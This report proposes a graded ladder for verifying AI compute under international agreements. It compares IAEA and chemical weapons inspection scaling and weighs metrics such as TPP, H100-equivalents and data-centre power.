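# Graded verification of AI compute, from annual declarations to continuous on-site monitoring

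## The idea of a graded verification ladder

Graded verification of AI compute is a proposed method for checking that states keep an international agreement on artificial intelligence. The more compute (computing power for AI) a state has, the more intrusive the checks on it would be. They would range from a yearly declaration for states with very little compute to foreign inspectors at data centres and monitoring devices on chips for states with a great deal. No treaty of this kind exists. Researchers have studied many of the individual checks, most of them since 2023, but have rarely asked how the checks should vary between states.

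Suppose two states have both promised not to train very large AI models without permission. The small state has 500 AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run models, all in one university computing centre. The large state has two million, spread over dozens of data centres. If the inspectorate, whichever body checks compliance, asked each state for an annual form and a two-day visit to one site, that would be plenty for the small state. In the large state, a one per cent error in the count would be 20,000 chips, forty times the small state's total, and the visit would almost certainly miss it. If the inspectorate instead stationed a permanent team in each state, the large state would get serious scrutiny, but several salaried experts would spend the year monitoring 500 chips that could do little harm.

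Calculating how small that harm is requires three units. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the total calculations in a job. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of that year took about 10^25 FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations performed each second. The small state's 500 chips, if they are all Nvidia H100s, reach about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at their peak. Because chips differ so much in speed, it helps to convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, each about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

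The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the speed of the chips. Chips never reach their peak speed in practice, so this estimate assumes they run at 40% of it. The small state would need about 19 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, and the 20,000 chips that the count missed in the large state would need about 15 days. The 10^25 figure is for 2024, and the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. If that pace held for two more years, a leading run would be sixteen times larger. It would take the small state about 26 years, and the large state's missing one per cent about eight months.

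### Why count compute

An agreement could in principle count researchers, data, money or electricity instead of compute. The case for compute is that chips are physical objects, inspectors can measure their capabilities, and very few companies make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas large-scale AI development needs big clusters of hardware in buildings that people can find. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a count could start at the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that electricity has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would intrude on the whole economy, and that code fits on a device small enough to hide anywhere.

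Compute is still only a proxy for what AI systems can do, which is the concern of an agreement. The same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. A developer can also rent capacity abroad, so the state that hosts the chips may not be the one that benefits from them. Baker and colleagues concede that any fixed limit will become less effective as chips get faster and algorithms need fewer operations. They think verification probably cannot prevent the spread of a given capability for ever, but can be used to monitor the newest and largest systems while others prepare defences. Their methods would also not necessarily detect small-scale use of a frontier model, which they admit might be dangerous. This gap matters most at the lowest level of a graded scheme, where the checks are lightest, because a state with 500 chips cannot train a frontier model but may be able to run one that somebody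 else trained.

### Rungs and tiers

A rung is one verification measure. The ladder examined here has five:

- Annual declarations: once a year the state reports how many AI chips it has, where they are and, if the agreement asks for it, what they do.
- Remote sensing: the inspectorate uses satellite images, heat signatures and power data to look from outside for sites that the state has not reported.
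- Periodic visits: inspectors travel to declared sites at intervals and compare what they find there with the declaration.
- Resident inspectors: staff stay permanently at the largest sites and watch equipment come and go.
- Hardware-enabled monitoring: features inside the chips, or devices attached to them, record how the chips are used.

A tier is a group of states that must accept the same set of rungs. In a hypothetical ladder with five rungs and three tiers, states in the lowest tier might submit declarations and accept remote sensing, those in the middle tier might also accept periodic visits, and those in the top tier might accept all five rungs. A designer can add a rung without adding a tier.

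Most of these measures appear among the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe, which they sort by whose consent each one needs. A state can use satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and informants against another state without its consent. Inspections need the host's permission, and location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need rules that bind the hardware manufacturers. A treaty can therefore exempt a low-tier state from measures that need a host's permission or special hardware. It can't exempt that state from its rivals' satellites, so on that rung the tiers can differ only in how closely the inspectorate looks. Informants and financial intelligence don't belong to a single rung, because they can produce a tip about any state at any time.

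### Three ways to break an agreement

A state that wants to cheat on a compute agreement can build a secret site, use a declared site for a forbidden purpose, or lie about what a declared site has been used for. For instance, it might report months of weather modelling when the chips were training a large language model.

Baker and colleagues turn the same possibilities into a list of things an inspectorate must establish. They adapted it from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. The list begins with declarations of who owns large quantities of AI compute and how they use it. The inspectorate then has two goals, to verify that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Each goal has two parts, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

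| What the state does | Example | What the inspectorate must verify (Baker and colleagues' label) |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a site | 20,000 chips run in an unreported warehouse | No undeclared large clusters exist (2.B) |
| Uses a declared site in secret | Chips reported as idle train a model at night | The state has accounted for all use of declared clusters (2.A) |
| Gives a false account of use | The state reports one model and trains another | Declared uses took place as described (1.A) |
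| Declares a forbidden use openly | An honest report covers a run that lacked approval | Declared uses meet the rules (1.B) |

Forbidden use of a declared site has two rows because a state can do it secretly or openly. Even open violations can go undetected, because an inspectorate that receives thousands of pages of training records may not notice that one approval is missing. The row on hidden sites covers both remote warehouses and hidden clusters inside known data centres. A cluster is a set of computing equipment and a data centre is the building that houses it, so a state can hide a cluster in an unreported hall of a building that inspectors visit every year.

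This report uses two terms from nuclear inspection throughout. A declaration is correct if what it reports is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing reportable. If a state lists thirty data centres with an exact chip count for each but owns a thirty-first, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors can test correctness by checking what the state has declared, but to test completeness they must search everywhere else, with no list to work from and no natural place to stop. A state can also be in breach when its declaration is both correct and complete, as in the last row of the table.

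All large-scale use of compute is either declared or undeclared, so a state complies if its declared use complies and it has no undeclared large-scale use. Baker and colleagues note that a state could get around this by committing a violation just below the threshold in each category and combining them. They propose a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the amount the agreement is meant to prevent. They also suggest that a verifier might settle for something like 90% confidence rather than certainty.

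A chain of this kind is about as strong as its weakest part. If an inspectorate has a 90% chance of catching each of the three violations at declared sites and a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a state that wants to avoid detection will build the hidden site, and the regime's real detection probability is close to 30%. Baker and colleagues note that this rule assumes that the state chooses rationally, that no path is much more expensive than the others, and that the state doesn't combine several small violations. Building a secret data centre for 20,000 chips costs far more than misreporting a run on existing chips, so the rule may overstate how readily a state would build a hidden site.

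Even so, the rule is a concern for anyone designing a ladder. Resident inspectors and monitoring devices, the two most intrusive rungs, are used mostly at declared sites. A state that moves up a tier and accepts both becomes much easier to check at those sites, but perhaps no easier to check anywhere else. Unless the search for hidden sites improves at the same time, the extra intrusion achieves little and encourages a determined cheat to hide its work.

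### Where matters stand

The proposals published so far mostly grade facilities or training runs rather than states. Wasil and colleagues target unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting system in which developers notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and computing providers confirm the notice before granting access. The system would initially cover only large runs. Baker and colleagues cover clusters with the power of thousands of high-end chips, used over multiple months. They count chips in different places as one cluster only when a single entity controls them.

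Grading by facility rather than by state can miss a large national total. If a hundred independent firms in one state own 900 chips each, none of them falls within scope, because scope starts in the thousands. Yet the state as a whole holds 90,000 chips, which its government might be able to requisition, and a ladder by state would place it well above the bottom. Grading by facility does leave small users alone wherever they are, whereas a ladder by state would have to be designed so that it doesn't burden a university laboratory simply because the country also has large data centres.

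The closest thing to a ladder is the proposal in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, from the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms-control research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The paper draws on the centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. When two states make a treaty, they nearly always inspect each other. Treaties among many states give the work to an institution about ten times as often, and institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Based on this pattern, the paper proposes a new organisation with layered powers. The first layer is continuous monitoring through a global network that gathers power-grid data, chip export data, patterns of cloud use and readings that operators volunteer. The second is on-site inspection,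 either as routine visits to "top-tier facilities" or in response to an anomaly or a member state's request. The organisation would also have the right to make challenge inspections outside the routine, which unusual compute readings would trigger automatically. The paper favours an automatic trigger because states have historically been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful patron.

This comes close to a ladder, since some places get more scrutiny than others and the order of measures is explicit. But the tiers apply to facilities, the proposal gives no criteria for the top one, and a state's total compute plays no role. The evidence is also thin. The database shows which arrangements negotiators wrote into treaties, not which ones caught cheats, and the proposal grew out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026. It also includes a warning that chemical weapons have barely changed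 since the 1990s while AI capabilities are superseded every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision.

Researchers disagree about how soon the more technical rungs could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites expert views on hardware-based checks between states that range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Baker and colleagues fall in between. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but that a capable state could probably get round the chip-based and device-based methods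 until much more research is done.

Governments have moved more slowly than the researchers. News coverage from October to early December 2026 reports no official step towards states verifying one another's compute. The United States and China discussed an emergency mechanism in September for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. Counting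 chips would not show whether the two countries were keeping it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time. They point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, so it has little information to pass on to China.

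Some official activity is loosely related to graded verification. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said on 3 December that each company in its voluntary AI accord would hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Those auditors will check the companies' model safety, not states' compute. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would come closer to one of the rungs by having the Commerce Department require location tracking for advanced chips sold abroad. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes the bill's progress through a House committee and into the Senate's annual defence bill. Such a law could put tracking mechanisms on a great many chips, but it would be one country's export rule and would not oblige the United States to let anyone track its own chips.

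## How nuclear and chemical treaties scale inspection to quantity

Two existing systems tie the amount of inspection to the amount of material a state holds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, on nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators of both systems had to decide how much of a substance matters, how quickly inspectors should notice that some is missing, and how many days of inspection a given stock justifies.

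### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make one bomb. Its 2022 safeguards glossary pairs this with a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The last column of the table gives the IAEA's traditional timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect that a state has taken a significant quantity.

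| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Inspectors' goals for detection time are longer for material that needs more work to become a weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, quotes IAEA guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is how long a state needs to turn the material into weapon parts. A state could convert plutonium metal in ten days, but the inspectors' goal is a month. The conversion times assume the worst case, though, in which the state has already built every facility it needs and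 tested the process with substitute materials.

### The inspection ceilings

In 1971 the IAEA's board approved INFCIRC/153, a model for its safeguards agreements. INFCIRC/153 limits how much routine inspection a state must accept at a facility. The limit depends on E, the amount of material in the facility or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger, measured in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne at 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms. Inspection time is measured in man-days. A man-day is up to eight hours in the facility for one inspector, and a man-year is 300 man-days.

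| Type of facility | Most routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Larger reactor or sealed store | 50 man-days |
| Other larger facility with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E man-days, or 450 if that is more |
| All other larger facilities | 100 + 0.4 × E man-days |

Under paragraph 79 of the document, the IAEA can carry out one routine inspection a year at a laboratory with 3 kg of plutonium. A large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, might handle 10,000 kg a year. For such a plant, paragraph 80 allows up to 30 man-days of inspection a year multiplied by the square root of the kilograms handled, which comes to 3,000 man-days, or ten man-years. A plant that handled a quarter as much plutonium would still be allowed half as much inspection.

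Less sensitive material has a lower ceiling on inspection. A plant that makes reactor fuel from 500 tonnes of 4% enriched uranium a year handles 800 effective kilograms, which allows up to 420 man-days of inspection. The ceiling for a plant with 800 kg of plutonium would be about 850 man-days.

The square root has no effect until a plant reaches 225 kg of plutonium, because below that the formula gives less than the minimum of 450 man-days. As a result, a laboratory that grows from 5 kg to 6 kg goes from one inspection a year to as many as 450 man-days of inspection, which gives its owner a good reason to stay at 5 kg or open a second laboratory.

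Because the ceiling rises only with the square root of throughput, larger plants get less inspection for each significant quantity. The ceiling allows 16 man-days per significant quantity in a plant that handles 225 kg a year, but only 2.4 in one that handles 10,000 kg. At that size, one bomb's worth is less than a tenth of a per cent of the plant's throughput, and a 1% measurement error would be 100 kg, or more than twelve bombs' worth. Inspector-days alone can't resolve a discrepancy that large, and INFCIRC/153 also provides for seals, surveillance equipment and the IAEA's own measuring instruments.

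These figures are maximums. Within them, the IAEA is supposed to inspect only as much as effective verification requires, taking into account the form of the material and the quality of the state's own accounting. It can also reduce checks at certain facilities once it has concluded that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. Greater confidence that a declaration is complete can therefore justify less work to check that it is correct.

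### The smallest and largest holders

The IAEA's 1974 *Standard Text of an Agreement* came with a Small Quantities Protocol that suspended most inspection procedures for the many states with almost no nuclear material. A state qualified if it had no material in a nuclear facility and stayed below fixed limits, such as 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium (weighted by enrichment) and ten tonnes of natural uranium. Ten tonnes is also the significant quantity for natural uranium, roughly the amount needed to make one bomb, so a state that qualifies should never hold that much.

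The IAEA had no way to check whether a state stayed within the protocol's limits. The state reported its imports and exports once a year, but it didn't have to give the IAEA an initial list of its material or let inspectors in. The IAEA also relied on the state to announce when it was about to exceed the limits. A state could therefore have exceeded them and kept its exemption by saying nothing.

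In September 2005 the IAEA's board recognised the problem and changed the protocol's standard text. States under the revised protocol must supply an initial report, tell the IAEA early about any planned facility, and give inspectors access. A state that has a facility, or has decided to build one, can no longer use the protocol. The board kept the lighter treatment for states with little nuclear material but gave the IAEA the means to check that they qualified.

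The change did not apply automatically to existing protocols. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 78 countries had amended theirs by September 2023, and the IAEA's General Conference was still urging the rest to amend or cancel theirs. A compute treaty would do better to include a right of access in its lowest tier from the start, even if inspectors seldom used it.

The largest holders of nuclear material are harder to cover. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) do not have to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered some or all of its civilian material and facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion on these states for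 2024 covered only selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only particular items.

Nuclear safeguards scale with quantity in states without nuclear weapons, but largely don't apply to states that have them. A graded system for compute would have to put its heaviest checks on the most powerful states, probably the United States and China. Bilateral arms control is a closer precedent, since the Soviet Union and the United States each let the other post inspectors outside one of its missile plants under the INF Treaty.

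### Chemicals and their schedules

Nuclear material has relatively few uses, but chemicals that can go into weapons may also go into plastics, pesticides or medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts these chemicals into three schedules. According to UK government (2016) guidance, the schedules are roughly based on how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. The convention also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because a state could adapt their equipment to make weapons.

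The figures below are yearly amounts at one plant site. They come from the OPCW's text of the convention, a reprint in Acts Online's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*, and the NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above | Yearly limit on inspections in one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost any production (some laboratories making under 100 g are exempt) | Every declared facility | No fixed number; depends on risk |
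| Schedule 2A, starred | 1 kg | 10 kg | Outside the combined limit |
| Schedule 2A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Outside the combined limit |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Outside the combined limit |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Combined limit |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Combined limit |

The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty sets the combined limit at three inspections a year plus 5% of the state's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 20 sites can receive four inspections a year, so the average site can expect one every five years. A state with 340 sites reaches the maximum. A state with 2,000 sites would still receive at most 20, so the average site would be inspected once a century. The limit excludes challenge inspections, which states have never used.

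Each state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time. Most production must happen at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. Inspectors can check a vessel's size during a visit, but they would have to reconstruct a year's output from records.

### Lessons for a compute ladder

The chemical treaty sets separate thresholds for declaration and inspection. The NACWC describes the inspection thresholds as generally ten times higher. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 chemicals and about seven for Schedule 3, but for most other organic chemicals the two thresholds are the same. Where they differ, inspectors learn from declarations about sites that are too small to inspect but might soon grow. This depends on states filing on time, which many have failed to do. A compute treaty might, for example, require declarations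 for sites with at least 1,000 chips and reserve inspections for those with at least 10,000.

Both systems also let inspection grow more slowly than quantity. In the previous section's example, one state has 500 chips at a single site and the other has two million. If two inspector-days a year were enough for the small state, inspection in strict proportion to chip count would require 8,000 for the large one, while a square-root rule applied to national totals would require about 126.

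The amount of inspection depends heavily on whether the rule applies to states or to facilities. If the large state has 40 data centres with 50,000 chips each, each data centre has 100 times as many chips as the small state. A square-root rule applied to facilities then gives each one 20 inspector-days, or 800 for the whole country. Under this rule, a state that splits its chips among more facilities gets more inspection. If facilities below a minimum size are exempt, however, a state can avoid inspection by splitting its chips among small ones.

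The nuclear and chemical systems limit this kind of evasion by grading both states and individual facilities. A state's total stock determines whether it qualifies for the Small Quantities Protocol, and the contents of each facility determine the ceiling on inspections there. The chemical treaty combines its national limit on Schedule 1 chemicals with thresholds for each plant. A compute ladder could likewise assign each state a tier based on its total compute and allocate inspectors' time based on the size of each site.

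### Where the analogy breaks down

Chips are harder to classify than chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention can put sarin and phosgene on different lists, but grading chips by type would only separate fast processors from slow ones, since the same chip can serve both lawful and forbidden uses.

Chips also lose their value within years, so a threshold set in chips would need regular revision. The IAEA can keep its significant quantity for plutonium at eight kilograms because that amount will be as dangerous in thirty years as it is now. The chips' loss of value also makes inspectors' misses less serious, since chips they fail to find this year will matter much less in five years.

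The most serious difference is that a chip can switch to a forbidden use without being moved. A state that takes plutonium from a declared store leaves a shortage, and it then needs time to turn the material into a weapon. The previous section estimated that 20,000 H100s could complete a 2024 frontier training run in about 15 days. An inspector who counted those chips once a month could find all of them in place after a forbidden run had finished.

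Chemical plants are a closer comparison for compute, because both can be put to forbidden use without moving any equipment. Inspectors at Schedule 3 plants therefore look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals as well as checking the declared activities. But chemicals can leave traces that inspectors can sample, while a processor keeps no comparable trace of past calculations unless someone has recorded them. Verifying compute would therefore require some check on use as well as a count of processors.

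Some of the IAEA's methods may transfer better than its formulas. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for AI equivalents. The criteria were technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political willingness and the time required. The paper discusses three of the tools in detail:

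- An open-source database was rated high. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reporting was rated medium, because AI companies already publish some safety information but would have to agree to publish more.
- A physical inventory, listing all the hardware in a data centre, was rated low, because no international body has the power to demand it.

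These ratings reflect how easily people could start now, and they don't measure how much cheating a tool would catch. A treaty that created an inspectorate would remove the main obstacle to the inventory. The inventory would then be the most useful of the three tools for a compute ladder, because inspectors can check a list of hardware against the machines in a building, while news reports will rarely include the number of chips inside.

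## Choosing the compute metric

A graded treaty needs a number that places each state in a tier. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium in kilograms, but compute has no equally obvious unit. The six practical candidates are a state's total stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the same stock measured in total processing performance (TPP), the size of its largest networked cluster, the electrical power of its data centres, the number of chips it acquires in a year, and the number of operations in its largest training run. None of them meets all four criteria for a good metric, which are that it tracks the danger the treaty is about, that outsiders can check it, that states find it hard to manipulate, and that it stays meaningful for several years.

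### How TPP works

The US government already has a legal definition of chip performance, because its export controls apply only to chips above a certain speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, at first multiplied a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Companies objected that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the measure with this formula:

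TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps that a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula starts with a 2. The bit length is the number of bits in the wider of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

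An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP because the bit length is halved. This figure is easy to mistake for the combined speed of sixteen H100s, which is also 15,840 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The 16 in the TPP formula is the number of bits, not the number of chips.

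Two further rules make the score harder to manipulate. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The score must also be for dense arithmetic, in which the chip processes every number. Nvidia's specification for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion operations a second, but only for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a proposal for metering computing capacity, halves this to get 989 trillion. If one state declared dense figures and another declared sparse ones, the second would appear to have twice as much compute from the same chips.

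Total TPP and total H100-equivalents are the same metric if the inspectorate always converts by dividing TPP by 15,840, as a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It does. The research organisation Epoch AI uses other definitions. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, or by their 16-bit speed if they do not support 8-bit arithmetic. In its database of supercomputers, Epoch AI divides a machine's highest speed at any precision by the H100's 8-bit speed, and warns that the H100-equivalent "isn't a well defined measurement". One machine in the database has 37,632 AMD MI250X chips, which are no faster at 8 bits than at 16. It counts as about 7,300 H100-equivalents by the database's method and about 14,600 by TPP. A treaty could use H100-equivalents as a more readable unit, but it would need to include the conversion formula.

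A declaration rule would also need to define which chips count. BIS's 2023 rule applied its strictest controls to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon was high enough. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* sets its floor at a TPP of 4,000 and a performance density of 4, which it describes as anything at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. A floor would exempt devices such as laptops, but it would also let a state own any number of chips just below it without declaring them.

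### Why the conversions drift

TPP counts one 16-bit operation as two 8-bit operations. This suits the H100, whose speed doubles when the bit length halves, but other chips may scale differently. Suppose a new chip ran 4-bit arithmetic at six times its 16-bit speed. Its TPP would be 1.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 16, and the higher score would count even if its owner did all its training at 16 bits.

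A bigger problem is that TPP ignores memory. The figures below for the H200 and AMD's MI325X come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl.

| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 141 GB | 141 GB |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 1.3 | 256 GB | 195 GB |

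A state that replaced all its H100s with H200s would show no gain in total processing performance (TPP), even though each chip would hold 76% more data in memory and move it 43% faster. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that higher memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory) lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

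Energy efficiency makes power a poor substitute for counting chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has about 199,000 H100-equivalents with 237 MW of power. Its three buildings each have the same power, and Epoch expects two more to match.

| Building | In operation | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
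| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

If these projections are right, the fifth building will have ten times the compute of the first on the same amount of electricity. An inspectorate that applied today's site average of 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt would overestimate the first building by two-thirds and underestimate the fifth by a factor of six. Epoch based its estimates on satellite images, regulatory filings and assumptions about which chips Google had available, not on a count of the chips in Omaha, so the table partly reflects those assumptions.

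US regulators have had to replace computing metrics before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that an older measure, composite theoretical performance, had failed to keep up with computer design. The older measure gave similar scores to cheap off-the-shelf systems and to specialised machines that mattered much more for national security. More recently, BIS introduced its first measure for AI chips in October 2022, replaced it a year later, and added memory bandwidth to one of its rules in January 2026. Under a treaty, many states would have to agree to each change.

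The decline of the H100 is less of a problem. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the chip accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. The H100-equivalent can remain in use after the chip is gone, as horsepower did after engines replaced horses, provided its formula still measures something useful.

### The six metrics compared

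| Metric | Does it track the risk? | Can outsiders check it? | Can states game it? | How fast does it date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed H100-equivalents | Well, for total capacity | Only by counting chips | Yes, if the conversion is vague | Moderately |
| Total TPP | Well, for total capacity | Only by counting chips | Less easily, with a fixed formula | Moderately |
| Largest networked cluster | Partly | Fairly well at big sites | Yes, by disputing what is one cluster | Fast |
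| Data-centre power | Roughly | Best of the six | Partly, by disputing what the power is for | Fast |
| Yearly acquisitions | Shows growth, ignores old stock | Well for imports, less so for home production | Yes, by buying before the count begins | Moderately |
| Largest training run | Well for past conduct, badly for capacity | Poorly | Yes, by under-reporting | Fast |

The installed stock, in either unit, is the best guide to what a government could do if it decided to break the treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should track chips rather than data centres. Chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, whereas more than 80% of data-centre power at the time went to work other than AI. Each chip model's performance is also fairly easy to check. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review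 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an independent laboratory must confirm the specifications of certain chips before they go to China, and it can test a sample from each batch. Counting the chips across a whole country would be much harder.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute, as Baker and colleagues conceded. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. None of the six metrics corrects for this, though the largest holders of compute benefit from better algorithms too.

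The size of the largest networked cluster is a better indicator of whether a state could train one very large model quickly. A 2023 US executive order used this metric. It required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, and 100 gigabits a second of networking bandwidth, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Another order revoked it in January 2025.

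Deciding where a cluster ends is difficult. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have more than 25 gigabits a second of bandwidth between them, or are networked to work together. Epoch AI's directory of large data centres groups buildings up to about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Developers can also combine sites, so a state's largest cluster no longer limits the size of its largest training run. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres. The metric also leaves out most of the world's compute. Epoch AI found in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that 13 large US sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide.

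Power is the easiest of the six for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts use satellite images, permits and company disclosures to model a site's power and AI compute. But a site with more power can have less compute. In the directory, New Carlisle in Indiana ranks first by power, with 1,037 MW, but third by compute, with 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents.

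A treaty would also have to specify which measure of power it uses. Epoch's figures are for the computing equipment, and cooling and other systems add 20–50%. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Even chips with the same TPP can draw different amounts of power. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports results from the same memory-heavy test on an H100 and an H200. The H100 needed about 350 watts to reach its peak memory bandwidth, while the H200 needed at least 550 watts to reach its higher peak.

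Yearly acquisitions are recorded, at least when a state imports its chips. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send a single recipient chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The exception was part of a January 2025 rule on the spread of AI chips, which the Commerce Department later announced it was rescinding, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). A yearly figure shows which states are growing fastest, but it leaves out everything they bought earlier. A state that expected the treaty could stock up first and then buy almost nothing. Tying a yearly limit to the market can keep it from becoming outdated. For example, BIS's 2026 rule caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States.

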